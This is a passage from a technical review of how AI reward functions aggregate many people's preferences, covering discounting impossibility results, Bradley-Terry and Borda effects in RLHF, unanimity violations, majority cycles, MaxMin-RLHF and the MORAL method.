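| Play always | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Work always | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow she faces the same choice with the same values, so she plays again. If she keeps doing this, she ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

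Her mistake comes from using the same weights every day. Tomorrow, she can either start working every day or play once more and then work. Seen from tomorrow, the extra day of play gains 0.5 on play and loses 0.3 on work, so it seems better by 0.2. Seen from today, the gain shrinks to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the loss only to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it seems worse by 0.02.

Pitis turns this into an impossibility theorem. He combines Harsanyi's premises with dynamic consistency, which requires a group's preferences today about what to do tomorrow to match its preferences when tomorrow comes. He also requires the method to work for any set of experts and to give every expert some influence. No group preference can meet all these conditions when the experts have different discount factors.

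The proof calculates the difference in value between two plans for the group in two ways. Suppose the agent takes some action now and then chooses between the plans, whose values tomorrow differ by d1 for the first expert and d2 for the second. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the group's difference today is a weighted sum of the experts' differences today, w1·γ1·d1 + w2·γ2·d2, where γ1 and γ2 are their discount factors. Dynamic consistency implies that it also equals the group's discount factor, γ, times the group's difference tomorrow, or γ(w1·d1 + w2·d2). These expressions are equal for every pair of plans only if γ1 = γ2 = γ, so the experts must have the same discount factor.

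On any given day, the weighted sum of totals still works under this result. But an engineer can't use the usual shortcut of adding the rewards at each step with fixed weights and training the agent on the sum. In the work and play example, the situation is the same every morning, so any ordinary reward function has an optimal policy that makes the same choice every morning. Such a function therefore can't make playing exactly once the only best plan.

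To fix this, Pitis lets the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and divides the result by the group's. If the group's factor is 1, the weights after one day are 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. On the second day, always working scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so she goes to work as planned. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective to keep the weights up to date, not its whole history.

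The theorem doesn't determine the group's discount factor. Pitis mentions several options, such as using the most patient expert's factor or rescaling the weights so they add up to 1 at each step. He regards the choice as an ethical question and warns against adopting an answer just because it seems to work. If there were one discount factor that everyone ought to use, the impossibility would disappear, but the designer would again be replacing the experts' actual preferences with idealised ones.

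Updating the weights also gives the most patient expert more and more influence. After ten days, the weight on play is only about 0.3% of the weight on work. Dynamic consistency commits the group to what its members wanted on the first day, even if they change their minds. Pitis thinks this is a strong reason not to insist on perfect consistency over long periods.

He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which gradually replaces the inherited weights with current ones. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much the past counts. During the first ten days of his test, the person comes to value occasional play, so a day of play is worth having only if she hasn't played recently.

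| η | Best plan | Value by the first day's preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At 0.9, the plan keeps 97% of the value possible under the first day's preferences, and the person still gets the occasional play she later wants.

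## One reward function fitted to everyone's comparisons

Harsanyi's theorem concerns utilities that the group already knows, but developers of language models usually have only a large collection of choices between pairs of answers, made by many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a single reward function to all these choices, ignoring who made each one, and then train the model to earn a high reward. The fitted function also combines many people's preferences into one score, but that score is not generally a weighted sum of those people's individual reward functions.

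### What the fit records

Most developers fit one set of rewards to everyone's choices, using the Bradley-Terry model that Barreto and colleagues used for individual raters. In this model, a difference of 1 between the rewards of two answers means a 73% chance that a rater chooses the higher-scoring one, and a difference of 3 means a 95% chance.

Suppose five experts compare routines A and B. Three put weights of 0.55 on safety and 0.45 on independence, so they score A at 5.5 and B at 4.5. The other two share the therapist's weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so they score A at 3 and B at 7. B has the higher average, 5.5 against 4.5. But if each expert always chooses the routine she scores higher, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fit places A above B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fit treats a four-point preference the same as a one-point preference because the comparisons record only which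 routine each expert chose.

Inconsistent choices carry a little more information. If each expert followed the Bradley-Terry formula with her own scores, the three would choose A 73% of the time and the two therapists only 2%. A would then win about 45% of all comparisons, and the fit would correctly place B first, though by a margin of 0.22 instead of 1. A stronger preference among the therapists would barely widen that margin, because they already choose B almost every time.

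Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a college-admissions chatbot trained on the choices of mostly well-off students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. The paper proves that no method that uses only such anonymous choices can always recover the ranking of options by average utility. The Bradley-Terry fit does recover it if people's departures from the average are independent random noise with the same distribution for every option. Systematic disagreement between groups, such as that between the richer and poorer students, generally violates that condition.

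### Borda counting

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when developers compare all pairs equally often and may give each option any reward, the fitted reward function ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats another one. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule, in which each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

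At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the number in the data, because otherwise changing that option's reward would improve the fit. An option with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so it has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins.

If the five experts also compare C, three rank the routines A, B, C and the two therapists rank them B, C, A.

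| Routine | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B now ranks first, although most of the experts prefer A to either alternative and none has changed her mind about A and B. The reversal comes entirely from adding a routine that no expert ranks first. The new ranking happens to agree with the average scores, but adding different routines could have had the opposite effect. The result therefore depends on which answers a developer chooses to show people.

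Borda counting also gives experts a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three experts who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

The same paper also tests pooling comparisons made by different criteria rather than by different people. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the more harmless answer in the other half. The researchers fitted one reward function to each half and one to the pooled data, then tested all three on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The function fitted to the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, the one fitted to the helpfulness data 52.4%, and the pooled one 25.1%. To lower the pooled rate,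 the researchers predicted a range of possible scores for each answer and judged the answer by the bottom of that range. The better of two versions cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy at predicting which answers people found helpful fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Unanimous preferences that the fit reverses

Borda counting at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option wins more comparisons. But a developer who needs rewards for answers nobody has rated must calculate them from features of the answers, and rewards calculated this way may no longer respect unanimity.

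Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the restriction under the name "linear social choice". Every voter has personal weights on a shared list of features, and the fitted reward must be a weighted sum of the same features. They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting and a wide family of similar methods can rank one option above another even when every voter prefers the second. This can happen even if the developer has every voter's complete ranking.

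Ge and colleagues start with three options whose two features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). If two thirds of the voters rank them in that order and one third in the opposite order, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the two features weights of about 0.47 and 0. They then add a near-copy of each option. The copy of (0, 0) has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, with the gain smaller than the loss. The majority prefer this copy because they care a great deal about the second feature, and the minority because they dislike the first. Adding the copies hardly changes the fitted weights, because options so close together have almost the same reward under any moderate weights. Nearly all the weight stays on the first feature, so the copy scores lower than the original even though every voter prefers it.

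Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains an incorrect set of weights. The error is easy to correct by giving the majority a large enough weight on the second feature.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduces the example to four options. This version also works when every voter's weights are non-negative, so it can be adapted to the care robot. Suppose two experts care only about safety and one cares only about independence. They rank four routines: B, B with a night light, E and F. The night light makes the widower very slightly safer and more independent.

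| Routine | Safety | Independence | Place for the two safety experts | Place for the independence expert | Fitted reward, with B at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B with a night light | 0.01 | 10.01 | 3 | 1 | −0.003 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.54 |
| F | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.86 |

The best-fitting weights are about −0.14 on safety and −0.15 on independence. All three experts want the night light, but adding it lowers the fitted reward. A robot trained on this reward would try to make the widower less safe and less independent.

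This result comes from the disputed pairs, each of which the safety experts win by two to one, whether the routines differ by 1 point of safety or by 5. To match these margins, the fitted reward has to rise by 0.54 from B to E and by 0.33 from E to F. Safety rises by 4 and then by 1, so a weight on safety alone can't produce both steps, but adding small penalties on both aims can. The night light changes the predicted probabilities so little that its comparison with B has almost no influence on the fit.

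Putting all the weight on safety would have given a much better weighted sum. It would rank the routines in the order F, E, B with the night light, B, and this ranking agrees with every majority and with the one unanimous preference. So the fault, at least in this example, is in how the weights were chosen.

Ge and colleagues first consider replacing individual votes with the majority's choice in each pair. This yields the majority ranking whenever some weights can produce it, but they prove that no rule that uses only majority choices can always preserve unanimous preferences in this setting. They then propose leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options that a majority ranks below it. The rule fills the final ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that some weights can put there without changing the places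 already filled or reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. Checking whether an option is eligible is a small linear programming problem. For the robot, the rule produces the ranking by safety.

The guarantee requires every voter's ranking to come from some weights on the shared features. If one person cares about something other than those features, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous preferences, in which case the rule returns no result.

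Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward function. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with suitably limited parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. Their examples use more options as the reward function becomes more flexible, so they don't show how often a very large network would fail on ordinary data.

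Hollender and Kraiczy show that when rewards are weighted sums, and under some further assumptions, unanimity holds if the compared pairs cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two options are the same distance apart in every pair. Comparisons among the robot's four routines are far from this ideal, because in nearly every one the safer routine allows less independence. Even with ideal data, the fitted reward function may contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

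Nasipuri and colleagues instead measure how far the features fall short of expressing what people agree on. They add a separate adjustment to each option's weighted sum, and look for small adjustments that make the rewards respect all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible without a contradiction. They also add a penalty for every pair that the weighted sum alone gets wrong, so that the weighted sum can be used without the adjustments.

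They tried this on 500 questions from a deliberation experiment in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. With 768 features, the linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%, respectively. These rates were measured on the rankings used for fitting, so they show that better weights existed for those data. They don't show whether the weights would work as well on new statements.

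### Majority cycles

Sometimes no reward function of any kind can match the majority's preference in every comparison. Suppose the robot can check on the widower at night by visiting his room, using a camera or relying on a door alarm. The nurse cares only about safety, the therapist only about independence and the widower's daughter only about privacy.

| Method | Safety | Independence | Privacy |
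| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Camera | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Alarm | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The nurse and the daughter prefer visits to the camera. The nurse and the therapist prefer the camera to the alarm, and the therapist and the daughter prefer the alarm to visits. No reward function can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to give visits a higher reward than the camera, the camera a higher reward than the alarm, and the alarm a higher reward than visits. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which a group's majority preferences form a cycle even though each member has a consistent ranking.

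In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward model captures a population's preferences if, in every pair of answers, it gives the higher reward to the one the majority prefers. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such a model exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, these preferences put the answers in a single order, and any rewards that decrease along that order capture them.

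They also argue that cycles are nearly unavoidable when there are many answers. If at least three raters each draw a ranking at random from all possible rankings, the probability of a cycle among n answers is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as n grows. The same holds if better answers tend to rank higher, as long as the weights that determine their chances of ranking high stay between fixed positive limits.

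The assumption that rankings are completely random is very unrealistic. Under it, five raters would all agree on only one pair in 16, but the violation rates in Nasipuri and colleagues imply that raters were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs scored. The version with unequal answers is more realistic, but it still assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from one common distribution and that no answer is overwhelmingly better than the others.

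The structure of people's disagreement can also rule out cycles. If the experts care only about safety and independence, and give neither a negative weight, any two routines swap order at most once as the relative weight on safety rises. With an odd number of experts and no ties, the expert with the middle weight therefore always agrees with the majority, so the majority ranking matches hers and has no cycles. The cycle in the night-time example was possible only because there was a third aim. Even when a cycle exists, it may involve only a few poor answers, and a reward function can still rank all the others as most people would.

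None of this rules out a weighted sum of utilities that the designer already knows. With equal weights, visits, the camera and the alarm each total 6, so they tie. If the therapist's weight were doubled, the camera would win with 9, against 8 for the alarm and 7 for visits. The totals cannot form a cycle because they are numbers. They can contradict a majority, since two people who slightly prefer visits may lose to one who strongly prefers the camera, but a supporter of Harsanyi's theorem wants stronger preferences to count for more. The impossibility result matters to someone who thinks that majorities should decide each pair, or who has only majority preferences to work with.

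For such people, Liu and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do as well as possible in pairwise votes against any rival. In the night-time example, the policy would choose each method a third of the time. They prove that, if there are no ties, the policy randomises exactly when no single answer beats every other by a majority. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but if there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer one of them, the policy always gives that one.

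### Giving priority to the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, approach minority preferences more directly. They assume that the population consists of groups, each with its own reward function, and define a group's alignment gap as the loss it suffers, by its own standards, when developers train a model on the pooled reward instead of the group's own. They derive a lower bound on this gap that is proportional to

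ε(1 − η),

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is its share of the data. The bound is largest for a small group with unusual preferences. The published outline of the proof squares the difference between the group's reward and the pooled one, which would seem to require squaring both factors as well, so the direction of the result is safer than its exact form.

The "impossibility" result is a weaker objection to pooled rewards than it sounds. If two groups have different best policies, any single policy, even one chosen to be fair, must fall short of the best for at least one group. Only separate policies, such as those based on personal weights, can avoid this.

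The proposed remedy starts with several reward functions, assigns each rater to the one that best explains their choices, refits each function to its own raters, and repeats until the groups settle. To maximise the reward of the worst-off group, the developer then trains the model by finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the model in that group's favour, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. As with other max-min objectives, if policies may randomise, the policy that achieves this aim also maximises a weighted sum of the groups' rewards for some choice of weights.

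In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The model trained on one reward function wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, whereas the max-min model wrote short, positive reviews.

In a larger experiment with Tulu2-7B, an open language model, GPT-4 simulated three pairs of rater groups with different preferences. The table gives the results for one pair. Accuracy is how often the single reward function correctly predicted a group's choices. Win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

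| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Whenever the groups were unequal in size, the single reward predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. Chakraborty and colleagues report that overall accuracy also fell, from 68.6% with equal groups to 56.8% at 10:1, but these figures weight both groups equally. If each person counts equally, accuracy at 10:1 is 68.9%, practically the same as with equal groups. Whether the single reward got worse therefore depends on the disputed ethical question of whether groups or people should count equally.

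In all three pairs of groups, max-min training did better for both groups than the single reward trained at 10:1. Part of that advantage may arise because the max-min model seems to have learned its two rewards from equal numbers of raters. Max-min training also did better for both groups than the single reward trained on equal groups, but by a smaller margin. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of one or two points mean little.

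These experiments don't show that a max-min rule is better than utilitarian averaging, which maximises the sum or average of people's utilities. A single Bradley-Terry reward counts wins and doesn't average the groups' utilities. To test the two principles against each other, a developer could learn a reward function for each group, then compare maximising their weighted sum with maximising their minimum.

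A utilitarian can object that a max-min rule ignores how everyone but the worst-off fares. Suppose one routine gives nine families 10 points each and a tenth family 4, while another gives all ten families 5. A max-min rule chooses the second, which takes a total of 45 points from nine families to give one point to the tenth. A family that didn't know which of the ten it would be could expect 9.4 points from the first routine and 5 from the second. The Pell Grant case also supports averaging, because the large benefit to a few poor students can outweigh the small annoyance to many others. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and averaging gives those people more influence than Borda counting does.

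Choices reveal only differences between rewards, so a developer can add any constant to one group's reward without changing the choices it predicts. But the constant can change which option a max-min rule selects. The original nurse scores A, B and C at 8, 2 and 4, and the therapist scores them at 3, 7 and 4. The lowest scores are 3, 2 and 4, so C wins. If the nurse's scores all rise by 5, the lowest scores become 3, 7 and 4, and B wins, although neither expert's preferences have changed. A weighted sum still ranks the routines the same way, since every total rises by the same amount. Both rules depend on how the developer sets the units of each person's scale, but the max-min rule also depends on the zero point.

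It is unclear whether real populations contain groups as distinct as the simulated ones. Eldagla and colleagues found no measurable benefit from personal weights among real raters. In the deliberation data, however, the five participants disagreed about roughly three quarters of the scored pairs. This disagreement could come from stable groups or from differences that change with every question. The max-min remedy suits only stable groups, because it assigns each rater to one group permanently.

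## A method that learns weights over experts' rewards

A reward function fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons doesn't show which expert wanted what. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) kept the experts separate in *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning). Their method infers one reward function from each expert's behaviour, then uses one person's answers to questions to learn the weights for adding these functions together. The experiments are small, but they show how learned weights perform when the simulated people answering the questions have preferences that are not weighted sums.

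### From demonstrations to weights

The method has five steps.

1. Each expert demonstrates the task. Inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it, then produces a reward function and an imitating policy for each expert.
2. The designer treats all non-negative weights, up to a fixed overall size, as equally probable.
3. The agent trains for a while on the average weighted sum, which uses the mean of the weights under the current probabilities.
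4. One person compares two behaviours that the agent has recently produced.
5. The designer uses the Bradley-Terry model to raise the probability of weights that predicted the answer and lower the probability of the others. The last three steps repeat until the questions run out.

Suppose the single-minded nurse and therapist give the demonstrations and the widower's daughter answers the questions. To keep the arithmetic short, let the weight on the nurse's reward be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with equal probability, and let the therapist's reward get the remaining weight. If the daughter prefers A to B, the probability that the nurse's weight is 0.2 falls from 33% to 0.2%, and the mean of that weight rises from 0.5 to 0.70.

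One answer probably shouldn't have that much influence, so Peschl and colleagues divide each reward function by the total reward that its own imitation policy earns. A is then worth 1 to the nurse instead of 10, the weight of 0.2 still has a probability of 24%, and the mean rises only to 0.56.

The questions also avoid the problem of comparing the experts' scales. If the nurse's numbers doubled, the daughter would still give the same answers, and the method could fit those answers by halving the nurse's weight. But this works only because the daughter does the comparing. The result is a weighted sum over the group, but the weights express one person's view of how much each expert should count. Peschl and colleagues say that this stage requires a single expert, and none of their experiments tests how several people could agree on the weights.

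The first step is also less reliable than it appears in the care robot example. When the researchers retrained agents on the inferred rewards, performance fell. They conclude that the rewards depend partly on the situations the imitating policy happened to visit.

### What the trained policy minimises

The inferred reward function also gives a model of how the expert behaves, in which she usually does what earns a high reward but sometimes does something else. The probability of a whole course of behaviour τ is proportional to e^(total reward of τ) times the probabilities of any chance events along the way. The first expert's model is p1, the second's is p2, and so on.

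Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem about an agent that maximises the weighted sum plus an entropy bonus of strength 1, with weights that add up to 1. Its policy π also minimises

w1·D(π‖p1) + ... + wk·D(π‖pk).

D(π‖p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(τ)/p(τ)) over the behaviours that the agent produces. The chance events have the same probabilities in π and p, so they cancel. This leaves, for each expert, the average log probability of the agent's actions, minus the average reward, plus a constant. The weighted sum of these divergences is a constant minus the agent's objective, so the policy that minimises the sum also maximises the objective.

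The average is over the agent's own behaviours, so the penalty is large when the agent does something that an expert's model makes very unlikely, but small when it never does something the expert often does. If a model gave some behaviour zero probability, the penalty would be infinite, and any positive weight on that expert would let them veto the behaviour. Models built from finite rewards give every behaviour a positive probability, so another expert's approval can outweigh the penalty.

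Suppose the robot chooses once between A, B and a compromise. The nurse's model picks A at least 98% of the time and B about once in 22,000, and the therapist's model does the same with A and B swapped. A robot that minimised the divergences in the opposite direction, D(p1‖π) and D(p2‖π), would imitate each expert half the time.

| Compromise available | How often the robot picks it if it imitates each expert half the time | How often it picks it under the theorem, at equal weights |
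| --- | --- | --- |
| C, worth (4, 4) | 0.25% | 15.5% |
| D, worth (6, 6) | 1.8% | 57.6% |

The theorem's rule moves the robot towards routines that neither expert's model makes extremely unlikely. This helps D a lot, but the rule still doesn't select C, because always choosing B has a lower average divergence. B's divergence is about 10 from the nurse's model and almost 0 from the therapist's, an average of about 5, while C's is about 6 from each. Averaging the divergences is the same calculation as adding the rewards, so it leaves out the same policies.

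The theorem doesn't apply exactly to the experiments, which add a hand-written reward for the main task, rescale the inferred rewards and use a weaker bonus. Peschl and colleagues interpret the divergences in this setting as a penalty that keeps the agent close to the experts while it pursues the task.

### Strict priority in the Emergency task

The first experiment uses a small grid with an agent, six lost people who need an escort, and a fire extinguisher in one corner. Each episode lasts 75 steps. The hand-written reward gives 0.1 for every step the agent spends at the extinguisher. The researchers inferred a second reward function from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained only to save people.

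A short program answered the questions by choosing the episode in which the agent saved more people or, if the numbers were equal, the one in which it spent more time at the extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that fits a single neural-network reward directly to the comparisons.

| Method | Questions | People saved, out of 6 | Steps at the extinguisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
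| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Single learned reward | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

Both methods saved nearly everyone, but MORAL's agent spent much more time at the extinguisher. It already saved people consistently after ten questions, and the remaining questions mostly increased that time. But the gap in the number of questions exaggerates MORAL's efficiency, because MORAL also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward, which the other method lacked.

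The learned weights came close to reproducing strict priority, even though strict priority is not a weighted sum. The task made this fairly easy because the program judged single episodes. For single episodes, a large enough weight on saving people can reproduce the priority exactly, as it did for the rescue robot. The result doesn't show that weights could do the same for someone who gives strict priority to the average number of people saved.

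Peschl and colleagues also plotted the agent's progress against a convex coverage set and found that the agent reached a point on the set. They had computed the set by trying different weights on the same two reward functions, so any policy that weights cannot select was missing from both the set and the agent's results.

### Target ratios in the Delivery task

The second experiment uses a larger grid, where the agent's aims are to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles. The agent has 12 opportunities for each but only 50 steps. The grid also contains eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. One simulated expert demonstrates helping and another demonstrates cleaning, and both avoid the vases. The reward for delivery is hand-written and ignores vases.

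This time the program that answered the questions had a target ratio, such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned. It chose whichever episode came closer to the ratio, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The researchers ran the method with every combination of 1, 2 and 3 as targets for the three aims, asking 25 questions each time. Most of the trained policies matched their ratios almost perfectly, and few did worse than another policy on all three aims.

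A target ratio is even less like a weighted sum than strict priority is. With a target of 1:1:1, the program would rank an episode with one delivery, one person helped and one clean tile above an episode with five, five and four, because only the first has exactly the right proportions. No weighted sum with non-negative weights could produce that ranking. An agent that followed the ranking literally could stop after three small jobs, but the weighted sum kept the agent working while its weights set the proportions.

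The close match probably depends on the shape of the front. When an agent has many small jobs to choose from and does the nearest first, each further job of one kind tends to mean giving up more of the others. A front like that mostly bulges outwards, so for almost any ratio, some set of weights selects a point near it. The questions also help, because they are about the agent's current behaviour. If it cleans too much, the answers lower the weight on cleaning until the proportions are about right. The final weights therefore depend on the jobs available as well as on the target, and might give quite different proportions on another grid.

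In a comparison on three of the ratios, the single learned reward produced roughly the right proportions but missed the Pareto front, and for two ratios it failed to learn to avoid vases. The researchers gave it 5,000 answers, which favoured episodes close to the average results MORAL had already achieved. The comparison therefore measures how well the single-reward method can copy MORAL's results, and provides little evidence about which method would serve a person better.

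### Hostile answers

Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and gave 25 answers that always favoured the episode with more broken vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training. Both experts had avoided vases, so the rewards inferred from their behaviour both penalised breaking them, and a sum of those rewards with non-negative weights cannot reward it.

This is an advantage over fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons, which could give negative weights to two aims that all the experts shared, as it did with the night light. The protection covers only what every reward function in the sum penalises. When the delivery reward was included, agents with a high weight on deliveries broke more vases, because that reward has no penalty for breaking them. The method also doesn't prevent someone hostile from putting all the weight on one expert and leaving the other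 with no influence.

### A person who wants the compromise

None of these simulated people wanted an unsupported policy. Suppose one did: the robot can only choose A, B or C, and the daughter picks C in every comparison that includes it. Whatever weights the method learns, the robot will choose C at most a third of the time.

With an entropy bonus of strength α, the probability of each routine is again proportional to e^(score/α). For any non-negative weights, the average score of A and B is at least C's score. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the average of e^(score/α) for A and B is also at least C's value. The robot therefore chooses C at most one third of the time, and reaches one third only if all the weights are zero and it is choosing at random.

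Asking the daughter more questions wouldn't help, because her answers would gradually push all the weights towards zero. Treating her choices as coin tosses predicts them better than any large weights do. A designer who noticed the weights shrinking would at least have a warning that the sum did not fit the daughter's preferences.

### Choosing the questions

MORAL picks the pair of behaviours for which either answer would rule out as much of the current range of weights as possible. In the Delivery task, the match to the target ratio improved as the number of questions chosen this way rose to 50, but with randomly chosen pairs the match was worse after 50 questions than after 25.

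The method also tolerated some random answers. The match became much worse when the program answered 10% of the questions at random, but further errors did less additional damage. Even with 30% random answers, well-chosen questions did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers. A person's mistakes are unlikely to be purely random, and no human gave demonstrations or answered questions in any of the experiments.

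The formula that Peschl and colleagues give scores a pair highest when the current probabilities predict an even split. Two identical behaviours also produce an even split, although asking about them would be pointless. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem with the measure √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where d is the difference between two answers on each basis reward and H is a matrix that records how much earlier questions have revealed in each direction. Identical answers have d = 0 and score zero, while a difference in a direction that earlier questions revealed little about scores high. Their method can also generate a new pair of answers that differ in the most uncertain direction, whereas MORAL has to choose from behaviours the agent has already produced.

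MORAL keeps a range of possible weights, which *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* found missing from later methods for language models. But MORAL trains the agent only on the mean weight, so until the next question, it would train the agent the same way whether the daughter's answers had narrowed the weight to almost exactly 0.5 or left everything from 0.2 to 0.8 equally likely.

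### Values and weights of rail travellers

Most later research still assumes that people differ only in their weights. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) starts from two sets of demonstrations, for instance from one expert who cares more about speed and another who cares more about saving energy. It then builds a set of compromise policies for different linear preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes experts who share features of states and actions but have private weights.

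*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applies the assumption to a Swiss survey in which 388 rail travellers each made nine choices between two routes. The method learns a shared numerical score for each of three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. It also sorts the travellers into groups, using a procedure adapted from *MaxMin-RLHF*, and each group has its own non-negative weights.

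| Model | Share of each traveller's choices it reproduces, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed scores for the values, then one set of weights | 75.0% |
| Scores and one set of weights learned together | 80.7% |
| Scores and three sets of weights learned together | 84.5% |
| One reward function with no named values | 96.4% |

In the three groups, about 262 travellers put nearly all the weight on comfort, 88 mostly wanted to save time, and 38 mostly wanted to save money. Sorting people by the nine choices each made would improve the fit somewhat even if there were no real groups. Trip purpose is better evidence that the groups are partly real, because the method did not use it to sort people. Business travellers made up 9% of the sample but 23% of the time-saving group, and shoppers made up 8% of the sample but 16% of the money-saving group.

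The result in the last row counts most against weighted sums. A single reward function for everybody that could combine a route's features in any way reproduced far more choices than three sets of weights did. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the travellers' utilities are too complex for linear weights on simple values. That may be right, but the figures appear to come from the same choices the researchers used for fitting. Since each traveller compared different routes, a flexible network could have memorised many of the answers. Only a test on new choices would show how much of the gap is real.

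The names of the values may also be misleading. With a single group, the method put 99% of the weight on comfort. The researchers had defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so they did not specify which was more comfortable. They suspect that the network fitted its comfort scores in these cases to the travellers' overall choices, so the scores may reflect things that have little to do with comfort.

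The improvement from 75.0% to 80.7% came from learning the scores and the weights together. The travellers' choices and the definitions of the values determine only which of two routes is better on each value, which leaves the network to learn the scores themselves. An example from the paper carries over to the care robot. Suppose an expert prefers routine A to B and B to C, and all we know about C is that it lies between the other two on both aims. If the network scores C at (3, 3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the right ranking, with totals of 6, 4 and 3. If it scores C at (3, 7), no weights work, because A beats B only when the weight on safety is above 0.5, and B beats C only when it is below 0.5.

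The same freedom could make it possible to represent an expert who ranks C first. If the network scored C at (6, 6), equal weights could select it. C was unsupported only because its rewards were fixed in advance. A designer has less room to adjust the rewards if they must also add up correctly over many days or predict choices between lotteries.

### Learning policies for a simulated society

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach from single choices, such as a rail traveller's, to a series of decisions made by an individual. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) does the same for groups. Its method learns the shared reward functions, the groups and their weights, and one policy for each group.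 It also keeps asking people about behaviours that the agent has recently tried. Each person gives only her own view of which behaviour serves each value better and which she prefers overall.

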